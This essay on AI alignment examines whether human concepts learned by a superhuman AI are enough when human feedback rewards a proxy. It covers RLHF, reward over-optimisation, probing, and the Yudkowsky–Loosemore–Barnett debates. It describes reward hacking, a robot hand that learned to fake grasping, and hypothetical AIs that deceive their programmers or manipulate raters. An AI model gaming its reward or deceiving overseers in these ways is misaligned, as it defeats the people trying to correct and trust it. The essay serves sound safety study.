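# Whether Human Concepts Inside a Superhuman AI Are Enough When Human Feedback Rewards a Proxy

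## The question and the background it needs

AI alignment is the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want. A system that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and pictures will probably contain something close to the concepts people think with, such as a tree, honesty or a good life. Researchers disagree about how much of the alignment problem that solves.

The alignment researcher Leo Gao used trees to illustrate the difficulty in *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* (2023). A person who sorts objects into trees and non-trees follows some procedure that turns sights and other sensations into an answer. The procedure gives the wrong answer for a good enough fake, especially if the person knows little biology. Yet she means real trees when she says "tree". If she learns that the thing in the garden is papier-mâché, she will say that she made a mistake,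 not that some trees are papier-mâché. Her procedure produces her behaviour, errors included, so a model trained to predict what she will say and do needs a good copy of that procedure but may never need the category of real trees.

In a comment under the post, Gao said he was pushing back against the claim that having human abstractions somewhere inside a superhuman AI is sufficient for things to go well. A serious case for optimism comes from Wentworth's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, which proposes that most human concepts summarise what is relevant far away, and that many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same ones. If so, much of what remains is pointing, which means making the system's planning aim at one particular internal concept. The counterclaim is that human feedback rewards whatever looks good to the person giving it, so training can leave the right concept in place but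 make a different one the goal. Superhuman capability matters to both sides because a system more capable than its judges may be able to produce fakes that no judge would catch.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the probability of a whole passage as the product of these probabilities. Training minimises the average negative logarithm of that product. This objective has no term for truth or usefulness. The model improves by capturing whatever regularities lie behind the text, including people's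 beliefs and mistakes, since people wrote much of it.

After this stage, a model continues text rather than answering questions. For example, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, gave Bush's name and dates in office, then stopped.

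The classic method for that further training comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), in which OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers gave the team 36 pairwise comparisons.

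The team then used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The standard link between scores and choices is a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the parameters that make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) across the dataset. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of them. Scores can therefore rank one answer above another, but they cannot by themselves show that either is good.

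An example from Liu and colleagues shows how little information each comparison contains. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions can change and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the longer answer, but the comparison doesn't record whether that was because it was correct or because it sounded careful. The reward model has to try to infer the reasons from many thousands of such choices.

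In the last stage the language model writes answers to a new set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person needs to look at these answers. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(prompt, answer) − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The KL term, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the model it started as. It is the average, over the trained model's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability of giving the answer to the starting model's. It is zero when the two models agree and grows large when the trained model produces text that the starting model would almost never have produced. The number β sets how heavily this difference is penalized. Developers include the penalty because they don't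 fully trust r. Liu and colleagues explain that without it, the model may drift away and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of getting better.

The recipe produced answers that raters preferred, which was its designers' standard for success. Raters chose the largest InstructGPT model's answers over plain GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size to GPT-3's own. Ouyang and colleagues described the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to any broader "human values". Even within that group, two contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time.

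Training in 2026 is more elaborate, and Lambert describes feedback training as one component among several. Developers also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and some train a set of specialist models and then distil their skills into one model. AI judges often replace human raters, but people are still involved. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that it trained the model towards a written constitution and that it engaged paid workers for "preference selection". The company's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the model lists preference data among the text it used.

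The change in training method does not remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that human ratings, AI judges and automatic checkers have the same weakness, because each is a simplified substitute for what developers want. An AI judge has its own blind spots, and a checker that tests only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess supported by made-up reasoning.

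### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A measurable stand-in of this kind is called a proxy. Lambert gives two versions of Goodhart's law, a well-known generalisation about proxies. Goodhart originally observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

As feedback training goes on, the reward model's score usually keeps climbing, while real quality climbs for a while, peaks, and then declines. Researchers call training past that peak over-optimisation. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model gets higher scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality. Lambert mentions models that learned to write long,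 confident answers that were no more helpful, and models that repeated rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model scored those tokens highly.

Wang and colleagues define the gap, for a given prompt and answer, as the true objective minus the proxy reward. They define reward hacking as training that shifts probability towards answers that raise the proxy while lowering the true objective. They argue that this gets worse with more optimisation because the model's answers change. Early in training, the answers resemble those the evaluator learned from, and the score tracks quality. Strong optimisation pushes the model towards kinds of answers that the evaluator has rarely or never seen, and for these the score can stop tracking quality.

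These scores and outcomes don't establish what has happened inside the model. A chatbot that has become flattering might no longer represent the facts correctly, or it might still do so and flatter users anyway. Researchers have to examine the network itself to tell these cases apart.

### Finding a concept inside a network

As a network processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. The list has 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA and 12,288 in the largest version of GPT-3. One can treat each list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in this space. An early hint came from word vectors, where the step from "queen" to "king" is roughly the same as the step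 from "woman" to "man".

The standard tool for finding such a direction is a linear probe. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, some that involve the concept and some that don't, and records the activations. She then fits a very simple classifier to them, one that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define the direction that, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) puts it, best separates the concept from its absence. The network itself stays frozen throughout. If the probe also gets new inputs right, then information about the concept is present in the activations in a form that is easy to read. (A reward model usually works in much the same way. Its score is typically a weighted sum of a language model's final activations, with weights fitted to human comparisons.)

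When a probe fails to find a concept in a model's activations, that is only weak evidence that the concept is missing, because the model may represent it in a form the probe doesn't test for. Researchers trained probes on a small model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers instead tested whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy in a middle layer rose to 99%. The model had represented the board by whose piece was on each square rather than by the piece's color. Lee and colleagues also collect cases where no single straight direction can capture a concept. For instance, some language models represent the days of the week in a circle.

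A successful probe can also mislead, because activations are so rich that a probe can sometimes read out things the network does not organise itself around. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) illustrates this with random networks, where a linear readout can recover almost any smooth quantity given enough random features. The labels can also be wrong. In Gao's tree example, if the person labelling the training pictures can't spot a good fake, then "real tree" and "looks like a tree to her" match her labels equally well wherever she is right, and "looks like a tree to her" matches them better on the fakes that fool her. High accuracy on her labels therefore cannot show that the probe has found real trees.

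Information can sit in a network without affecting what the network does. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), a study of models that recognise individual animals, treats intervention as the stronger test, in which researchers change the activations along the direction that represents the information and see whether the output changes. In the best-known demonstration, researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude 3 Sonnet and strengthened it, and the model's text shifted towards the bridge as a topic. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recall that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations, and they warn that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from finding it there.

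### Three questions and three candidate goals

People who argue about whether human concepts are "in there" are often arguing about different things, and it helps to keep three questions apart.

- Does the model have the concept? Probes bear on this, with the cautions above.
- Can training, or an engineer working on the network directly, point at the concept and make it the system's aim? Success here takes more than the concept's existence, because whoever does the pointing has to pick it out from its close neighbours.
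- Does the concept drive behaviour? Interventions bear on this, but they leave an ambiguity, since a concept can affect behaviour as information or as a goal. A historian of astrology has a detailed concept of a lucky birth date and uses it constantly to explain what believers did. She doesn't plan her own life around it.

An AI system could use human concepts in the same way as the historian. In the comments under his post, Gao describes an AI whose goal is unrelated to anything people care about, and which uses the helpful human concepts "it has lying around" to deceive people.

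What might a system trained on feedback end up aiming at? A gardening robot, for example, might be rewarded by raters who use photographs to score how many trees it has planted.

One candidate goal is the intended concept, the one the raters were trying to pick out. A robot with this goal plants living trees and doesn't value papier-mâché ones, even if they look convincing in photographs.

Another possible goal is to get the raters to record a tree, even if they do so because of their limits or mistakes. A convincing fake would meet this goal as well as an oak, so a robot with this goal will build fakes if they are easier to make. Gao's large-scale example of this outcome is a universe filled with pictures of smiling humans.

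The remaining candidate is a quantity inside the system that matches no human concept. It may have tracked the ratings closely during training without corresponding to trees or to raters' opinions of trees. Gao calls what such a system would pursue "microscopic squiggles". Nobody can predict what the system would build once it was free to choose, because no ordinary word describes its goal.

All three goals can lead to the same behaviour and the same scores in an ordinary orchard with competent raters and clear photographs. They lead to different behaviour when the raters make mistakes or when the robot meets situations unlike those in its training.

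## 2007 to 2014: machines that understand a wish but do not serve it

The dispute began before anyone had trained a chatbot on human ratings. Most of the early texts came from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that studied how to make very capable AI safe. Both sides still cite these texts but disagree about what they were meant to show.

### The wish

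Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a small time machine. The user specifies an outcome, and the pump keeps resetting time until that outcome happens. It can also make an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. If it resets time 99% of the time when a coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails, the odds of tails go from even to 99 to 1. The pump has scanners and some pattern-matching software, but it has no mind and takes no instructions in English.

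Now the user's elderly mother is inside a burning building, and he can't go in because he is in a wheelchair. He holds up her photograph and sets the pump so that a reset becomes less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump makes any future in which the user presses its emergency regret button extremely unlikely, so a burning beam falls on him before he can reach the button. If he had ruled out explosions, his mother might have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck.

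Each patch rules out one bad way of granting the wish but leaves countless others. Yudkowsky asks whether the rescue would be worth the life of the family dog, or of a convicted murderer, or every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. People work out answers to such questions only when they need them, and almost anything they value can turn out to matter. He concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The shortest full description of a person's judgements, whose length is called their Kolmogorov complexity, is finite but long.

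The pump doesn't understand anything, so it can't misunderstand the user. The story is about how much information a safe goal has to contain, not how hard it would be for a machine to learn that information.

### The smiling faces

The debate turned to learned values the following year, when Yudkowsky replied to a proposal Bill Hibbard had made in 2001. Hibbard had suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that the more intelligent machines might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that tiny smiley faces would certainly not fool it.

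Much of Yudkowsky's response in *Magical Categories* (2008) concerns learning the category. He starts with a story that may not be true, and whose source he had never managed to trace. Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. The network then sorted 100 new photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

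He then counts the possible concepts. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. If a concept is any way of sorting those images into positives and negatives, there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled image rules out only half of the concepts that remain, so no realistic training set could single one out. What the machine learns depends mostly on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some concepts over others that fit the data equally well.

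Suppose a training set labels three smiles as positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative. The machine then encounters a smiley face built out of molecules. A rule that counts this as a smile and a rule that doesn't can both fit every label. The right answer seems obvious to people because they know what they want the machine to do. Someone sorting paintings, for example, would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Labels also can't settle questions that nobody had faced when the examples were made. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece would not show a machine when it is right to switch off life support, because life support did not exist then.

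The end of the essay is about what the machine aims for. Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard succeeds and that the machine's category covers exactly the facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work. Once it controls advanced manufacturing, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. A commenter pointed out that the machine would have a strong motive to hide this. It could manufacture far more smiles later than it could earn through good behaviour, so it would do best to convince its programmers that it had grasped what they meant.

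In 2004 Hibbard had revised the plan so that people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say yes. The gardening robot fails in the same way when it aims to get its raters to record a tree.

The argument about learning has held up less well than the argument about aiming. Counting concepts would equally show that no network could learn to recognise cats from photographs, yet networks do. Whether a network learns the right concept depends on its inductive bias, as Yudkowsky himself says, and we can't tell from the count whether that bias is good or bad. The argument about aiming assumes perfect learning, so better learning can't refute it. But Hibbard chose smiles as the target, and a smile is a symptom of what people want. The example therefore shows that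 a perfectly learned concept can be a disastrous goal if it is the wrong concept, but not that engineers would fail if they had the right concept and tried to aim a machine at it.

*Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that a nearly correct goal may be worth almost nothing. Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, which finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. In his view, there is more than one value whose omission alone would ruin the future, though this isn't true of every value. He offers these cases as illustrations and says that a full defence would draw on 75% of what he had written for the blog *Overcoming Bias*.

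### Would a clever machine notice the mistake?

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Richard Loosemore attacked this family of scenarios. In the title scenario, a machine programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everybody on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward. In a version that MIRI published, the machine rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore thinks these stories contradict themselves, because the machine is supposed to be so intelligent that nobody can stop it, yet it believes that benevolence might mean forcing people into something they violently oppose. He says most of us would question the sanity of a person who suggested this.

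Loosemore blames an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, that the machine never doubts its conclusions. He argues that a real machine would know that its abstract symbols only loosely match the world, that its probabilities can be wrong and that it has to cut its searches short. If its programmers told it that the dopamine plan came from a design error, the machine would have to reply "I don't care" for the scenario to work, and Loosemore doesn't believe that any coherent intelligence could tolerate the contradiction.

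Loosemore predicts that the machine would instead redesign itself to weigh a great many weak constraints at once, as he thinks human minds do. He says there are about seven billion working intelligences of that type and none of the rigidly logical type. In a longer version for the forum LessWrong, he says only that the change would "(probably)" make the machine safer. A reader there objected that the drip and the smiley faces were just illustrations. Engineers can guard against any particular failure they have imagined, but there will be many they haven't.

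Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, had answered an earlier statement of Loosemore's argument in 2013, and his answer became the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care." He argued that a machine that knows what its programmers meant will act on that knowledge only if its goals already give it a reason to. Programmers have to write those goals into an early, limited version of the machine, before there is a superintelligence to interpret them. In a passage that Matthew Barnett (2023) quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Bensinger argues that programmers can't avoid this problem by telling the early version to adopt better values once it is clever enough to understand them. That instruction also has to be turned into code, at a stage when nothing in the machine knows what the programmers mean by it.

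This does answer the charge of contradiction. A machine that maximises pleasure can correctly believe both that its programmers meant something else and that the drip will produce the most pleasure. These beliefs are consistent, and admitting that it makes factual mistakes gives the machine no reason to change its goal. Similarly, Barnett quotes a MIRI paper's observation that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't come to abhor contraceptives.

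Loosemore's argument works better for a machine whose goal is to do what its programmers intended. Such a machine would be foolish to ignore their protest, because the protest is evidence that it has misread its own goal. The two sides came close to this point when they discussed "checking code", a component that compares the machine's goals with what the programmers say they wanted. Yudkowsky thought this an extremely good idea, but he worried that the machine might rewire the programmers' brains to make them approve. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to consult its programmers would rewire them first. The answer depends on what the checking code tells the machine to do. If it must ask before it acts, it can't rewire them first. But in Yudkowsky's example the machine was instructed to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with the code, and rewiring them would be a very effective way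 to do that.

The prediction that a badly designed machine would repair itself has the same weakness, since a machine would rebuild itself around its makers' intentions only if it already gave those intentions some weight. Bensinger's reply has a weakness too, because it assumes that a machine's goals are set before it understands people. If a machine learns to understand people while it is still weak enough to correct, its builders can try to use that understanding when they set its goals. Loosemore didn't show that they would succeed, but the order of events would no longer rule out success.

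### The argument reopens after GPT-4

Language models did develop in that order. By 2023 GPT-4 could discuss ethics sensibly, although it was far from superintelligent. Barnett argued that MIRI's writers should therefore think alignment is somewhat easier than they had thought before.

His argument depends on distinguishing between understanding, specifying and caring about human values. An AI understands human values if it knows what people would approve of. People have specified those values if they have a function they can consult that takes any outcome and returns a verdict they can read. An AI cares about the values if it acts to bring them about. An AI that understands everything might still lie or stay silent, and then its understanding wouldn't give people such a function. Having the function wouldn't by itself make any AI care about those values.

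Barnett's claim is about specifying human values. GPT-4 can say in plain text whether an outcome is good, with accuracy approaching an average person's. He expected that people could soon ask the same of models that also handle images and other media, and use the answers as an "adequate" human value function, meaning one about as good as human judgement.

He also argued that MIRI had once counted this among the hard parts of the problem. Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a talk the next year, Soares discussed the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

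Yudkowsky replied in the comments that at no time since 1996 had he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would give a thumbs-up. He said the hard part was getting anything into a machine's preferences, and that the complexity of human values made this harder because there was more to get in. He wrote that better prediction helps as smoother ball bearings would help someone trying to build a perpetual motion machine. His 2024 preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* makes the same distinction. Soares, whom Barnett also quotes, remembered people saying that of course an AI could work out what humans value, and that "the hard bit is in making it care". Barnett protested that he had never accused MIRI of thinking a superintelligence wouldn't understand people.

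The early texts partly support both sides. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the real problem was "one of communication", of conveying the boundaries of categories such as "good". That sounds a lot like specification, and Barnett is right that specification now looks easier. But in the same essay, Yudkowsky supposes that the machine has a perfect category of smiles, and the outcome is still disastrous. The Outcome Pump fails partly because its user can't tell it what he means. A language model removes that obstacle, but a system that understands what he means must also be motivated to act on it.

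One commenter framed the disagreement in terms of program length. If human values are complex, they are a small target that training is unlikely to hit by luck, but a programmer can now refer to them with a short instruction to ask GPT what is good. A pessimist replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others found the comparison unfair, since a stranger is slow and lacks context, while a language model inside the system could follow the system's reasoning at every step. They have a point about the quality of the advice, but the system must still be motivated to follow it.

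Bensinger explained why he expects accurate beliefs to come more easily than good preferences. In his phrase, reality "bites back" against false beliefs. A flaw in reasoning that impairs an AI's grasp of human psychology will probably make it worse at economics too, so training on many kinds of task tends to correct the flaw. But an AI that doesn't value human welfare need not be any worse at economics. Another commenter replied that developers can penalise bad conduct in training just as they penalise bad predictions.

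Bensinger replied with the example of an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that acting as its programmers wish will let it do this, it earns the same rewards as an AI that shares their goal. He added that an AI that has picked up half of human values is under no pressure to acquire the rest. The commenter disagreed, arguing that feedback gets finer as training goes on. For instance, an AI that has learned never to lie will later be penalized for refusing to lie to Nazis. This is a fair answer about half-learned rules, but it doesn't address the pi calculator, which would learn the exceptions too so that it could get to calculate pi.

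According to another comment, as a model's picture of the world improves, it takes less extra information to pick out human values within that picture, but also less to pick out any rival goal. If training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits the data, given what the model already knows, then the result depends on how simple human values are compared with their rivals. A better world model can make every goal easier to specify without changing which one is simplest. This seems to me the most serious objection to drawing broad optimism from GPT-4's answers, though it does not refute Barnett's narrower claim about specification.

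Both sides made some concessions. Bensinger accepted that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to reach GPT-4's command of language before it could match people at science, and called this an update to some of their models. Yudkowsky acknowledged that they hadn't worded their old explanations with anything like GPT-4 in mind. One pessimist replied that language models were a small point in favour of success, because an AI might think in sentences that people can read, but that the rise of deep learning was a huge point against it, because neural networks are so opaque.

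Barnett had said from the start that he wasn't claiming GPT-4 cares about human values. A year later, in a review of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he regretted his careless wording but stood by the content. He now emphasized how language models behave, writing that they usually do what the user meant and don't pursue the literal wording of an instruction to a catastrophic extreme.

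### Optimising against the answer

Barnett mentions that one could hypothetically "hook up" a function specifying human values "to a generic function maximizer". GPT-4's answers might not remain reliable if used this way. The maximiser would search for whatever outcome the model rates highest, which risks over-optimising the model's verdict, a proxy for human values.

Suppose a model wrongly praises one outcome in a million, and rates these outcomes above every good one. Someone who asks it a thousand ordinary questions will probably never see a mistake. A system that compares a billion outcomes will find about a thousand of these mistakes and choose one. The molecular smiley face would be a mistake of this kind. Barnett knows of the problem, which LessWrong writers called edge instantiation, but he doesn't explain how an average person's level of judgement would avoid it. He argues that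 it would be unreasonable to demand much more than that level, since the 2007 essay asked only for the judgements a person would make. That is a fair reading of the essay, but it doesn't make those judgements safe to maximise.

A better defence is that nobody has to build the maximiser. A system can draft a plan much as a person would and then ask whether the plan is acceptable. The answer can be far less accurate than it would need to be if the system searched for the highest-rated plan in existence. One commenter similarly pointed out, in discussing the enchanted broom, that people can already connect a language model to a robot and have it carry out small tasks sensibly without giving it a ranking of every possible state of the world. The commenter expected MIRI to reply that this will stop working once systems make plans that people can't supervise.

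Another participant was willing to say that current language models do care about people's preferences. In this participant's view, the problem was always to make powerful AIs care robustly, so that they pursue what people want rather than people's approval, and keep doing so under far more optimisation. The participant said that language models nobody could jailbreak, even without separate input and output filters, would change their mind. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules. Someone writing one is also searching for an input that the model misjudges, but with much less computing power than a superintelligence would have.

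## 2017 to 2022: why human judgements are a proxy for what people want

The early essays were about imaginary machines, but in 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained real systems on human judgements, in simulated worlds and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a reward model on the answers and then trained the system to score highly on it, as OpenAI later did with InstructGPT. They then showed the raters clips of the new behaviour.

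With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary training on the true scoring rule in a set of simulated robotics tasks. Raters needed three to five seconds per comparison and judged less than 1% of what the systems did. The team also taught a hopping robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, although nobody had written a formula for a backflip. People could now convey a goal they could recognise but not specify, which the owner of the Outcome Pump could not do.

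When fitting the reward model, the team allowed for human error only crudely, by assuming a 10% chance that a rater had answered at random. Random mistakes average out over many comparisons because they favour neither clip, but mistakes that most raters make in the same direction don't average out.

Raters also can't penalise what they can't see. The standard versions of the robotics tasks include a penalty for large torques (turning forces in the robot's joints). Torques aren't visible in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. This made the test fair, but raters who only see video would never teach a real robot to avoid straining its motors.

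In a better-known failure from the same year, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts that evaluators watching a video sometimes believed the hand was grasping the ball when the hand was only in front of it. They gave positive feedback, and the hand learned to look as if it was grasping. More ratings of the same kind of video would have made the reward model better at predicting the evaluators' mistake, whereas a second camera might have exposed it. Training strengthened whatever behaviour earned approval, which could produce this result even if the system had no plan to fool anyone and no concept of grasping.

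### One choice, two explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a very clever learner can't work out where people go wrong and correct for it from their behaviour alone.

They illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. That gives her a full house, which beats anything Bob could have unless he holds the other two tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, but he is unlikely to hold them, and Alice calls.

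Alice may want money and have called because the odds suggested that Bob didn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win a big pot, and have called because his confidence suggested that he did have them. These goals are opposites here, but each explains her call equally well when paired with the matching belief about Bob's cards. If Bob has the tens, she made a mistake if she wanted money and judged correctly if she wanted him to win. If he doesn't, the reverse is true.

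The general version of the theorem models a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants it. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the policy, π = p(R), which is what the person does in each situation. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

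Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. They find that some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are about as simple as possible. One is that she wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does. Another is that she always manages to do exactly what she wants, and a third is that she wants to do anything except what she does, and fails every time.

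An explanation that fits someone's behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so it can't be much shorter than a program for that behaviour. Each absurd explanation adds only a few lines to that program. A sensible explanation has to add much more, because it must separate preference from bias everywhere. For example, it would have to specify how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the same number has less effect on what they will pay for wine.

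Choosing the simplest account of someone's behaviour doesn't even let us work out whether she likes a thing or hates it. We can take any sensible account of her, reverse everything she wants, and reverse her planner so that it pursues the opposite of its goal. The new account predicts exactly the same behaviour and is barely longer.

These results depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. They show that penalizing a program's running time as well as its length doesn't make the approach work.

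People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these beliefs don't come from observation alone. They also point out that someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head might see whether she had calculated the odds from the cards or studied Bob's manner. But that person would first have to know what the symbols in the procedure stood for.

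A language model is trained on a vast number of people's explanations of each other's actions, so it has probably learned many of these assumptions. Using them is consistent with the theorem, but designers have to decide that the model should treat the explanations as a guide to what people want. If the model treats them as more behaviour to predict, it still faces the original problem of inferring what people want from their behaviour.

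### What happens when a system optimises the score

A reward model can also go wrong when the judgements behind it are sound. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training and replaced the human raters with a program that knew the true score. Some of the agents trained this way to play the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long volleys. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and training had maximised that part.

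A search for high scores also finds a judge's rare mistakes, and an example shows how the damage grows. Suppose 99% of a model's answers are honest. Their true quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's scores match it exactly. The other 1% are deceptive, with a true quality of −5 and a judged score of +4. The system generates some number of answers and keeps the one with the highest judged score.

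| Answers generated | Chance that at least one is deceptive | Average judged score of the chosen answer | Average true quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.77 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 63% | 3.45 | −2.2 |

With ten answers, the chance that all are honest is 90.4%, and the best of ten honest answers averages 1.54. If any answer is deceptive, a deceptive one is almost always chosen. The average true quality is therefore about 0.904 × 1.54 + 0.096 × (−5), or 0.91. With 100 answers, the chance that all are honest falls to 37%.

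True quality peaks when there are eight answers to choose from. Beyond about three dozen, choosing the best-judged answer is worse than choosing at random, even though the judge is exactly right about 99 answers in 100 and the judged score keeps rising. The decline depends on the numbers used. Honest answers have no upper limit on quality here, so a search through a million answers would find honest ones that score above 4, and true quality would recover. It wouldn't recover if a longer search also found ever more convincing deceptions.

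Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of rise and fall in language models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. They called it the "gold" model and defined its score as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

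They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, as in the example above. The gold scores followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

- R is the average gold score, measured from zero at the starting model.
- d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model, so it measures how far optimisation has moved the answers. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 6 for a thousand answers.
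- α sets how quickly optimisation improves the gold score at first.
- β sets how quickly those gains wear away. It has nothing to do with the β that weights the penalty in feedback training.
- log is the natural logarithm, and α and β take different values for the two methods.

With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted scores well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope becomes infinite.

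Larger reward models were harder to exploit. Under reinforcement learning, a single α fitted reward models of every size, and β fell smoothly as the models grew, so the peak came later and higher. Under best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Each curve still has a peak as long as β is above zero.

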